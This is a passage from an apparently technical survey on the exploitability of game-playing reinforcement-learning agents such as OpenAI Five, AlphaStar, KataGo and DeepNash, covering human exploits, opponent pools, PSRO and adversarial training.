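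No one has published how often training reached particular situations, but OpenAI reported that its Dota 2 agent had played for about 45,000 years in total by April 2019. At 45 minutes per game, that is roughly 500 million games, about nine times as many as the attacked KataGo network had learned from. A strategy that came up in one Dota game in 100,000 would still have appeared in about 5,000 games, so we can't assume that training never reached a situation just because it looks strange to human players.

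### The 2017 one-on-one bot

OpenAI's first public Dota agent played a one-on-one version of the game. In August 2017, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the agent had been undefeated against many top professionals over the previous week. Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a fuller account, which included a loss to the professional Pajkatt.

Pajkatt bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains charges when the enemy casts spells, and the player can use those charges to heal. He lured the bot into a fight and healed with the wand and other items. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. It chose its items from a few dozen builds (fixed sets of purchases), and Pajkatt's build wasn't one of them.

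Pajkatt's early-wand build is the clearest coverage gap in any of the Dota cases, because it was missing from the list of builds used in training. Neither copy of the bot could buy the early wand, however long they trained. OpenAI added the build to the list and kept training, much as Libratus's developers had their poker program fill in missing bet sizes overnight.

Three days after Pajkatt's win, another professional, Sumail, noticed that the bot had learned to cast its main attack spell out of the enemy's sight. Spells cast this way don't charge the enemy's wand, a rule OpenAI's team hadn't known, so the bot had apparently learned a specific counter to wands. But OpenAI doesn't report any games that tested the new bot against Pajkatt's build, and it made other changes that week. The bot may have learned the trick from other builds that included a wand.

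Self-play also corrected one problem without any new items. Midway through the week, the newest bot began losing a lot of health at the start of each game. OpenAI found that the bot was baiting its opponent, another copy of itself, into attacking too aggressively. With further training, the copies learned to counter the bait. Evidently, self-play can fix a bad habit when a copy of the agent is able and likely to punish it.

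OpenAI then let visitors to The International, Dota's main annual tournament, play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. The successful methods fell into three groups:

- **Creep pulling.** The player got the bot's creeps to chase him just after they appeared, and repeated this until dozens were following him around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- **A speed advantage.** The player bought two items that made him much faster than the bot at the start, killed it once, and then used his lead to kill it again.
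- **Early spells.** Several very skilled players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five attack spells in a short time.

OpenAI wrote that the bot could be confused "in situations very different from what it's seen", and that the team could fix these weaknesses in much the same way as the one Pajkatt exploited. But OpenAI had already moved on to the five-player game, and it reports no retraining to fix them.

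The coverage explanation fits some of the three methods better than others. The speed items may have been missing from the list, like the early wand. Creep pulling needed no special item, so a copy of the bot could have tried it. But self-play would rarely find it by chance, because pulling a few creeps achieves little and a copy would have had to keep pulling creeps for a long time before it helped. The early spells required so much skill that the bot may simply have lost to good play.

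Unusual play also didn't always work. One player tried to distract the bot by rushing it with his courier, a unit that normally carries items from the shop, and failed.

### The 2018 losses

OpenAI Five lost five of the eight games it played against strong teams in August 2018. The results below come from Berner and colleagues. In the games with several couriers, each hero had its own courier that enemies couldn't kill, instead of the usual single courier per team, which can die.

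| Opponent | Date | Couriers | Results (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of commentators and former professionals | 5 August | Several | Won (22), won (25), lost (36) |
| Team Secret | 9 August | Several | Won (17), lost (49), lost (39) |
| paiN Gaming | 22 August | One | Lost (52) |
| Chinese star players | 23 August | One | Lost (46) |
| Team Lithium | 5 October | One | Won (49), won (48), won (32) |

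In the game the agent lost on 5 August, the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it. Its network estimated a 2.9% chance of winning before the game began (OpenAI, 2018), so the loss wasn't a misjudgement. KataGo, in contrast, typically predicts that it will win until just before it loses a loop of stones.

The two losses at The International in late August are harder to explain. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had switched from several couriers to a single one only six days before. Because several couriers could constantly deliver healing items, the agent had learned to attack nonstop, a style that the normal rules don't support. It therefore had little practice with the single-courier game.

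If the courier change had caused the losses, that would be a coverage error, but OpenAI didn't believe it had. The games against Team Secret support this view, because the agent lost two of three while it still had several couriers. OpenAI instead blamed too little training, bugs, and the parts of the agent that still ran on scripts. Staff also changed the training settings by hand in the final days before the tournament, which may have been another cause. Berner and colleagues conclude that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose these settings.

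All five losses lasted at least 35 minutes, and the three wins that month took 25 minutes or less. Berner and colleagues write that early versions of the agent relied on big team fights and had no way to recover once they fell behind. If both copies of the agent play this way, most self-play games may end quickly, giving it less practice at long ones. But OpenAI hasn't published the lengths of its training games. A team that can't win early will also tend to lose late, whatever games it trained on. Part of the problem may have been that training gave too little weight to distant rewards, since Berner and colleagues found that a skilled agent improved when they extended its planning horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes.

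By October, the agent could win long games. It beat Team Lithium in games of 49 and 48 minutes with the preset heroes from The International. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training compute, and reports that the new version won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost at The International.

More training made the agent much stronger, which suggests that many of its earlier mistakes weren't permanent. The improvement may not have come from visiting new states, because OpenAI also changed the network's size and some of the rules in the same period, and more training also improves how a network evaluates familiar states. Irpan (2019), in a blog post written after the match against OG, argues that once an agent is nearly as good as professionals, catching up with them is mostly a matter of training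 time. On that view, the agent lost in 2018 because it was a weaker player overall, not because of a particular blind spot. The teams that beat it at The International never played the improved agent in a reported match, so nobody tested whether their strategies still worked.

### The 2019 Arena

OpenAI then tested whether people could exploit the agent by letting anyone play against it in OpenAI Five Arena from 18 to 21 April 2019. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that the agent didn't learn during the event, so a team that found a winning method could repeat it. The Arena was therefore much closer to a search for a best response than any stage match was.

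The agent won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%, but Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. In the games that both sides finished, the agent won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. Some people who quit may have been about to lose, so the true win rate is probably between these two figures.

The losses were also concentrated among a few teams. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won at least once, and one won ten games in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would do that only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a method that worked reliably. The overall win rate doesn't show this because most teams didn't use that method.

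According to ONE Esports, another gaming site, the team relied on split-pushing, which means attacking several lanes at once and avoiding team fights. Its players killed the agent's creeps before they reached the team's base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so this protected the base even when the agent's heroes got there. The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the ancient was exposed, the agent was slow to defend it.

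This description comes from a news report, and Berner and colleagues don't analyse the games that the humans won. If it's accurate, the team avoided the situations in which the agent was strongest. An agent that favours team fights should rarely have met a self-play opponent that avoided them for a whole game. But the lane assignments forced training opponents to spread out for part of some games, and among hundreds of millions of games, some must have included attacks on several lanes, though perhaps not in the form that the humans used.

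The item randomization had a similar limit. Berner and colleagues point out that a team with randomly altered items is likely to play worse than one with its usual, carefully chosen items. Training could therefore include an unusual item many times but never an opponent who bought it for a good reason. Poker programs had the same problem when their training opponents could make every bet but rarely made those bets with the hands that would have hurt the programs.

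GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that nobody found the kinds of easy exploits that work against human-programmed bots. It also reports that the 115 players who beat the agent had an average rating of 6,500, far above an ordinary player's. In Go, by contrast, a novice-level attacker can beat KataGo. Some of the 42 Arena losses may have been ordinary defeats by excellent players, especially since the first was to Alpha Red, a professional Thai team.

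But the Arena lasted only a few days, so we can't conclude from its win rate that the agent was hard to exploit. After the event, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and network. Rerun took about a fifth as much compute to train as OpenAI Five and won more than 98% of games against it. If the two played each side equally often, OpenAI Five's exploitability is at least about 48 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

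Rerun was a stronger player in general rather than an adversary trained to find one weakness, so its wins don't show which states OpenAI Five misjudged. They do suggest that the design of the final network wasn't limiting OpenAI Five. OpenAI had adapted the old network to more than twenty changes in the game and the code, and its skill levelled off below that of a new network with the same design. Some of the old network's mistakes may have come from the way its weights had developed, and further training might not have corrected them.

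### Scripts and missing information

Some of the agent's weaknesses fit neither explanation well, because the network didn't control every decision. Scripts chose its items, decided which ones to keep ready for use, and moved the courier. According to ONE Esports, Brockman tweeted during the Arena that "scripted components are a clear weakness that won't change with training". He added that the agent could still learn many aspects of the game, including invisibility.

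Invisibility may be a mixed case. Players normally need particular items to see invisible heroes, and the agent's network couldn't choose to buy them. More training might have taught it to defend better with the items it had, but not to buy others. OpenAI also banned invisibility in its earliest five-player matches, in June 2018.

The agent had similar difficulty with wards, items that reveal part of the map. Wards should help against split-pushing by showing where enemy heroes are going, but the agent often dropped several in one place. nadipity, an OpenAI team member who opened the team's Reddit question session during the Arena, wrote that a script decided when to buy wards. Another member suspected that the agent dropped them to free up space for more valuable items. A third wrote that wards had gone much worse than expected, and that in such a complex project it was hard to tell whether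 something was difficult for the agent or the developers had made a mistake.

The agent also lacked some information that humans can see. OpenAI's June 2018 post describes a spell that rains projectiles on an area. Until shortly before the post, the network's input did not include this area, so the agent couldn't distinguish it from a safe one until the damage began, just as a poker program can't distinguish two hands that have been merged. The agent learned to walk out when its health fell, but more training couldn't have taught it to avoid the area in advance. This is the clearest approximation error among the Dota cases, although OpenAI could fix it by adding an input.

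One of OpenAI's changes to its Dota 2 network shows how rarity and limited capacity can combine. The agent originally used the same output to target spells in fights and to choose where to teleport on the map. Teleporting is much rarer, and Berner and colleagues explain that the learning signal from fights would have drowned out the signal from teleporting. They gave teleporting a separate output. More examples of teleporting might also have worked, so the developers couldn't have determined from a low visit count alone whether to change the data or the network.

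Players watching the Arena games thought the agent reacted to what it saw but couldn't plan ahead or anticipate hidden enemies. In the session that nadipity opened, a developer replied that extra predictions from the network showed the agent committing to particular towers 60 to 90 seconds in advance. That is evidence of some planning, but not of an ability to anticipate hidden enemies. Nobody tested the players' theory by, for example, starting games from states where a hidden team was about to attack.

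### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

StarCraft II is usually played by two players, who each gather resources, build a base, train an army and try to destroy the other's buildings. Each picks one of three races, which have different units. As in Dota, most of the map is hidden unless a player has units nearby, so players have to scout.

AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games and then trained in a league of agents. It therefore started with a wider range of strategies than OpenAI Five, which had to discover its own. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind used a different agent in each of MaNa's games, so he couldn't learn one agent's habits and exploit them in the next game.

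MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar in a live match on 24 January 2019. He flew a few powerful units to the edge of its base in a transport and began attacking. AlphaStar's army, which had been advancing across the map, turned back to defend. MaNa loaded his units into the transport and left. When the army set off again, he returned, and it turned back again. He repeated this several times while building an army that could win a direct fight, then attacked and won.

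A human player would normally leave a few units at home to deal with the transport. AlphaStar didn't, which looks like a blind spot, and commentators quickly treated it as one. Attacks from transports are common in human StarCraft, so the games it imitated must have included many. But opponents who repeat the attack and retreat every time the army comes back may have been rare. A league agent would have had to discover that this works against an opponent who always responds with the whole army. DeepMind hasn't published how often that happened.

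The new version also had to move a camera around the map like a human player, whereas the December agents could see all the visible parts of the map at once. It may have defended badly because it had to switch the camera between its base and its army. DeepMind reported that the camera version was almost as strong as the December agents on its internal ratings, but those ratings came from games against other agents, which may not have harassed it as MaNa did. The camera version had also trained for only seven days, and DeepMind described it as a prototype.

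MaNa's win therefore has at least three possible causes: the camera, the short training, and a weakness that the December agents shared. Trying the same harassment against one of the December agents would have helped to distinguish these causes, but DeepMind published no such test. The win was also only one game, and MaNa may have won mainly because he had already played five games against related agents and knew roughly what to expect.

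### AlphaStar on the public ladder

From July 2019, later versions of AlphaStar played on StarCraft's European ladder, the public system that matches players of similar rank. They used a camera-like view and had limits on how quickly they could act. DeepMind reported in October that the final version had reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. An agent could therefore play very well with a camera-like view, although the later agents also had much more training and a larger training league.

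AlphaStar played anonymously on the ladder, against people who had agreed that they might face it. Anonymity made its rating fairer, because opponents played as they normally would, but it also made the ladder a poor test of exploitability. Opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar had no reason to try unusual strategies, and they couldn't count on a rematch to try one again. In the OpenAI Five Arena, players knew they were facing the agent and could play it repeatedly.

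Players who studied the replays reported that AlphaStar scouted less than they expected and was slow to change its army when the opponent switched to different units. They suspected that its precise control of units made up for weaker strategy. These are judgements, and no one has published a count of how often either problem occurred or how many losses it caused.

Even if the reports are right, they fit both explanations. League opponents may rarely have switched armies late in a game, so AlphaStar had little practice at responding. Or it may have seen many such switches and failed to learn the right response. A third possibility is that AlphaStar didn't scout and so didn't know about the new units, in which case its mistake was the decision not to scout. To separate these cases, researchers would need to show the agent the enemy's army and check whether its choices improved.

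### Open play since 2019

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor after the Arena, and developers said in the Reddit session that this was partly because each Dota update would have required more training. AlphaStar's ladder run also ended in 2019. No later agent for full Dota 2 or StarCraft II seems to have had a comparable public test, so nobody has checked whether newer training methods would stop split-pushing or repeated harassment.

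The closest successor is an agent that Tencent built for Honor of Kings, a mobile game similar to Dota. In May 2020, Tencent let highly ranked players challenge it repeatedly over several days and offered rewards for beating it. Tencent reported that the agent won about 98% of more than 600,000 games, a far larger trial than the Arena. But this win rate, like the Arena's, can hide a winning strategy that only a few players discovered.

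OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were never available long enough for people to search for a second weakness after the first was fixed. People have tested KataGo, which anyone can download, for much longer.

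## Wider opponent pools and other fixes

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against past versions of itself, and AlphaStar trained in a league of hundreds of agents. Both trained against an opponent pool, which is a set of different agents. A pool is meant to leave an agent with fewer weaknesses than training only against itself would. However, most of the evidence is about whether pools make agents stronger, not whether they make them harder to exploit.

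### What a pool changes

In the two-decision game, self-play gradually stops producing move B, and the agent can then forget the right reply. Suppose instead that half of the training games are against opponents picked at random from a pool of 100 agents, one of which always plays B. B then comes up in about 5,000 of every million games, however long training lasts, so the agent keeps practising the right reply and doesn't forget it.

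A pool can also help with traps that take several moves to set, because a member that has learned the trap sets it every time. But some member has to discover the trap first. If every member avoids a kind of position, adding similar members leaves those positions unvisited.

Adding opponents can't fix a network that still misjudges a kind of position after ample training on it. Filling only some of the gaps in the pool can also do harm. In a small example from Waugh and colleagues, giving the training opponent one missing action made the program more exploitable because another action was still missing.

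### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the best-known pool, which they call the league. Every agent first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 games. Twelve agents then trained at the same time: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three races. Frozen copies of these agents were regularly added to the league as new players, and after 44 days it had almost 900 players.

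The main agents are the ones DeepMind later tested against people. They played 35% of their games against each other's latest versions and 50% against all past players in the league. The other 15% were against old main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.

A main exploiter trained only to beat the main agents. It played their current versions, or older copies when it was losing too often to learn. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a copy of it joined the league and it restarted its search for a weakness from the imitation network. League exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league, and had a 25% chance of being reset each time a copy was saved.

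For games against past players, the league favoured difficult opponents. The chance that an agent met player B was

f(w_B) / Σ f(w_C)

where w_B is the agent's win rate against B and the sum runs over all the players C it could meet. The usual choice of f was (1 − w)ᵖ, with p setting how strongly the league favoured the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against 899 players and 10% against one exploiter. If every player were equally likely, it would meet the exploiter in 0.1% of these games. With p = 2, it meets the exploiter in 26% of them. Once it wins 95% against the exploiter too, the share falls back to 0.1%, and it rises again if the agent forgets the answer.

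OpenAI Five's pool also favoured opponents that could still beat the current agent, but it contained only past versions of that agent. AlphaStar's exploiters could adopt a strategy that beat the main agents but was weak against other opponents, much like the cyclic attack in Go.

### What DeepMind's ablations measured

An ablation removes part of a system to see how much that part contributes. DeepMind ran its ablations on one map, with one race and shorter training. The results below show the effect of adding exploiters.

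| League | Main agents' rating | Whole league's score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| League exploiters added as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents. That set included 20 league exploiters from the full league, so it may have favoured main agents that had trained against similar opponents. The last column shows a league's expected result when it and another league each choose their best mixture of players. Vinyals and colleagues treat this as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only strategies that some league has already found. It also includes the exploiters as well as the main agents, so a league's score can improve without its main agents becoming harder to beat.

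A second set of ablations used main agents only and varied their opponents.

| Training opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past players, all equally likely | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Past players, harder ones more often | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half current agents, half harder past players | 1,540 | 71% |

This is good evidence that a pool of past players reduces forgetting. The pool added little strength, though. Agents trained by self-play alone rated almost as high as agents trained on a mixture of self-play and games against the pool, and agents that never played current opponents were much weaker.

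The league also depended heavily on human games for its variety. An agent trained without them was rated 149, far below the 936 that imitation alone achieved. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries air units, so it rarely practises with air units long enough to use them well. This ablation had no exploiters, which might have found some of the missing strategies, though an exploiter that starts without human games faces the same difficulty.

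During the main training run, the main exploiters did worse over time, even though they kept starting afresh. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies that DeepMind kept out of the league, such as an early attack with flying units. Both results suggest the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But each exploiter had limited time, and the 17 strategies came from agents that hadn't trained specifically to beat the final AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games don't measure exploitability directly, and MaNa's win was over an earlier prototype.

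### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's league relies on hand-chosen roles and percentages. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more systematic method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It starts with one random strategy for each player and repeats these steps:

1. Play the strategies in the pool against each other and record the average results in a table.
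2. Use the table to choose how often each player should use each strategy, for example by solving for an equilibrium.
3. For each player, train a new agent against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new agents to the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with an agent that always plays rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the best mixture of the two is to play paper every time, so the next response is scissors. Once the pool has all three, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no response can beat it on average. An agent trained only against its predecessor would have gone from scissors back to rock.

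With exact best responses and an equilibrium mixture, this procedure always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. In the worst case, it has to add every possible strategy first, as it did here. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture. Each agent in the final rock-paper-scissors pool loses every round to one of the others, so a developer who releases only one of them is not protected from exploits.

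In large games, PSRO has to train approximate best responses, and it can stop too early if that training misses a weakness. Good responses may also take a lot of compute to train. The original cyclic adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, so training a hundred responses with that much compute each would take 14 times as much as training KataGo.

PSRO can also leave gaps in coverage. Lanctot and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an equilibrium mixture may not generalize to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. If the mixture in the two-decision game never plays B, a new agent gets no practice at the reply, even if the pool still contains an older opponent that plays B. They therefore give every strategy a minimum share of the training games. If 10% of games are spread evenly over 100 strategies, each strategy appears in at least 0.1% of games.

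### Fresh attackers against pool-trained agents

To test whether pools reduce exploitability, researchers need to freeze a pool-trained agent (the victim) and train a new attacker against it. Czempin and Gleave (2022) did this in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. The opponents in the pool shared a network type and a goal and differed only in their random starting weights. Each trained for as many steps as the victim.

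In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps started losing, on average, to attackers with fewer than 15 million steps of training. When victims had trained against 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as long. This protection took about 80 times as much compute, and attackers that continued to 50 million steps still beat the pool-trained victims on average. Attackers against self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. By 50 million steps, the self-play victims looked more robust, although Czempin and Gleave suspect that this reflects unstable training of the attackers.

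In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out by watching. Attacks succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore these messages, but self-play victims could be confused by them. Training against two opponents removed most of the problem, and using up to 16 didn't clearly help further. The mistake looks like a coverage error, since the same kind of agent mostly stopped making it after training against slightly more varied opponents.

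Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many states it has. Simple Push has only a few broad strategies. The results in Go are less encouraging. A human player would see the cyclic attack as a single broad strategy, but training against nine adversaries that used it did not teach KataGo's network to handle all its variants.

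Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, reports a test of more elaborate opponent pools in the fighting game Street Fighter II, using *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark for competitive agents. In fictitious self-play, an agent trains against all past opponents with equal probability. The league was much smaller than AlphaStar's, with four agents learning on each side. After training, Ding froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained new exploiters against it until they stopped improving. The figures are for the left and right player.

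| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Best rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league and PSRO produced much stronger agents, but exploiters beat them about as often as they beat agents trained without a pool. The differences were mostly within the margins of error, which were as large as five percentage points. Ding concludes that methods such as the league and PSRO can improve robustness, because exploiters won 99% of games against an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent. That comparison doesn't show that the pool itself helped, since two agents learning without a pool held up about as well against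 exploiters. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

But these agents weren't very strong. The built-in opponent had a rating of 1,395 on the left and 1,541 on the right, so the best right-hand agents had not overtaken it. We also can't tell from win rates close to 100% whether the exploiters needed longer to beat the league, as the attackers did against the larger pools in Laser Tag.

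Exact calculations in other games don't show an advantage for pools either. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measured exploitability in five large games with hidden information, over more than 7,000 training runs. It compared general-purpose policy gradient methods with methods based on fictitious play, CFR and double oracle (the procedure that PSRO generalizes). None of these specialized methods did better than the general-purpose ones. The result may not carry over to much larger games such as Go or StarCraft, but it removes one common reason for assuming that a pool must help.

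### Pools, strength and the cost of finding weaknesses

Pools can also slow an agent's progress. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared three sets of training opponents in Big 2, a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. Each agent trained on 320,000 games and then played 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted opponent. An average player would win 25%. The table shows win rates against the strongest script for PPO, a policy gradient method, and Monte Carlo Q, which learns to predict the final score after each move.

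| Training opponents | PPO | Monte Carlo Q |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the agent | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Past copies | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| The strongest script only | 37.8% | 29.9% |

Patwa suggests that older copies waste training time because the agent practises against mistakes it can already punish. AlphaStar's ablations also suggest this. But in Big 2, the gap of 2.9 percentage points for PPO over 1,000 games could easily be chance, and each figure comes from a single training run. Patwa also measured only win rates against fixed opponents and didn't train an exploiter, so the past copies may have made the agent slightly weaker but harder to exploit. Patwa notes that their variety might help more in longer training.

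Exploiters avoid some of this waste because they look for current weaknesses, but training them takes a lot of computation. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, put AlphaStar's training at about 3,000 GPUs and 500,000 CPUs for 44 days. They tried to find weaknesses faster by giving the exploiter an extra reward for reaching states that the victim rates as bad for itself.

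Bairamian and colleagues tested this in the sword-fighting game For Honor, where an exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of its games against the frozen main agent. In just over 100 hours, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters, while ordinary exploiter training produced 13. Shorter runs of the new method had produced 11 in the first 24 hours, so progress slowed considerably. The main agent may have had fewer weaknesses left, or the remaining ones may have been too hard for these exploiters to find. The main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters, but the researchers didn't test either agent against a fresh attacker.

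Their shortcut would probably be less useful for finding the cyclic attack. Because KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays high until just before it loses the loop, the extra reward would discourage the attacker from setting the trap. In Connect Four, an exploiter that relied entirely on an opponent's unreliable evaluation failed to learn, but one that gave the evaluation only a small weight learned faster than an ordinary exploiter.

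### DeepNash and equilibrium-seeking training

Another approach is to change the learning rule so that self-play settles at an equilibrium without a pool of opponents. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, DeepNash, plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. It learns from self-play and doesn't use search.

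DeepNash compares each player's strategy with a reference strategy. If a player chooses move a and its opponent chooses move b, the player's reward becomes

r − η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η · log(σ(b) / σ_ref(b))

where r is the normal reward, π and σ are the two players' current strategies, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A player pays a penalty for a move it now chooses more often than its reference does, and gets a bonus for one it chooses less often. In theory, learning in this altered game settles at a single point instead of cycling. That point isn't yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the algorithm makes it the new reference and repeats the process.

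Matching pennies illustrates the method. Each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. The equilibrium is to show heads half the time. With a starting reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time, the first round settles with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. In later rounds, these frequencies move closer to one half.

The bonus for neglected moves should also help coverage somewhat, because it makes moves such as B disappear more slowly. But DeepNash still learns only from the moves it makes, and the proof of convergence doesn't cover errors in its network. The network also gives every move some probability, including terrible ones. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues therefore removed very unlikely moves late in training and filtered out remaining obvious mistakes during play. Removing moves during training may have made some states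 rarer.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third in its all-time ranking. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues describe it as robust to opponents who try to exploit it. They say that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego, so this claim is based on theory and match results, not on measured exploitability.

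### Comparing the fixes

Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a robust Go program. It shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, attackers should need a lot of compute to beat it, and extra search should efficiently overcome its weaknesses. The last column of the table shows how each fix does against similar standards.

| Fix | Error it addresses | Evidence | Cost | Result that would show failure |
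|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent pool | Coverage error, forgetting and cycling | Less forgetting in AlphaStar; fresh attackers still won in Laser Tag and Street Fighter | About 80 times the compute for 80 opponents in Laser Tag | A fresh attacker needs no more training than against plain self-play |
| Seeded starts | Coverage error | AlphaZero went from solving 4% of the Penrose chess puzzles to 96%; KataGo still lost to new loops | Under 1% of KataGo's training games, plus the work of finding positions | The agent still misjudges held-out positions of the same kind |
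| Larger or different network | Approximation error | A hybrid network lost 24% of games from loop positions, against 70% for a convolutional one; a transformer still lost to a retrained adversary | Usually a new training run | The same attack works after equal training |
| More search | Either error, if search reaches the end of the fight | It stopped the pass attack at 32 visits; the cyclic attack still won 72% at 10 million | More than an hour per move at 10 million visits | The attacker's win rate barely falls as visits rise |
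| Equilibrium-seeking training | Mainly cycling | DeepNash won 84% of its ranked games | No pool to train, but no exact check in large games | A trained attacker wins far more than perfect play would allow |
| Repair during deployment | Coverage error, one weakness at a time | Libratus added missing bets overnight; one attacker's win rate against KataGo fell from 65% to 3% | Losses before each repair | Attackers find the next weakness just as cheaply |

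Some of these fixes work better together. Seeded starts need few resources, but somebody has to know about the trap already. Exploiters can find traps that nobody has thought of, although Tseng and colleagues note that training directly against an adversary uses data less efficiently than training from chosen positions. KataGo's developer combined the two by taking seeded positions from the attackers' games. Go-Exploit can automate part of this by starting games from an archive, but the archive contains only positions that play or search has already reached.

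Developers also need to notice when a fix has stopped working. If the agent keeps improving on held-out examples as training adds positions, more data is still worth adding. If its performance on them levels off while it does well on the examples it trained on, trying a different network is the more sensible next experiment.

### An attack of the strength used in Go

Ding's exploiters and the Laser Tag attackers were less well equipped than the cyclic adversary, which searched ahead using KataGo's own policy network, though the Laser Tag attackers trained for up to twice as many steps as their victims. The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had also trained against a simple pool of their opponents' older versions, and they still lost to attackers with far less training.

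The closest test in Go is the final victim of Tseng and colleagues' iterated adversarial training. It trained against a small pool of opponents, its current self and nine adversaries. The last adversary, which it had not trained against, still won most games at 4,096 visits with 26% as much compute in total. But the nine earlier adversaries came from one lineage and all attacked loops, so this result doesn't show how well training against a wider league would have worked.

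Since AlphaStar isn't available to attack, a researcher could train one copy of KataGo in a league, with exploiters that regularly restart from scratch, and another by self-play with the same total compute. New attackers would then train against each copy. If the league copy took ten times as much compute to beat, the wider pool would have provided real protection, even if an attacker eventually won. If both copies took about the same compute to beat, it would have been better to use the training compute on seeded positions or a different network.
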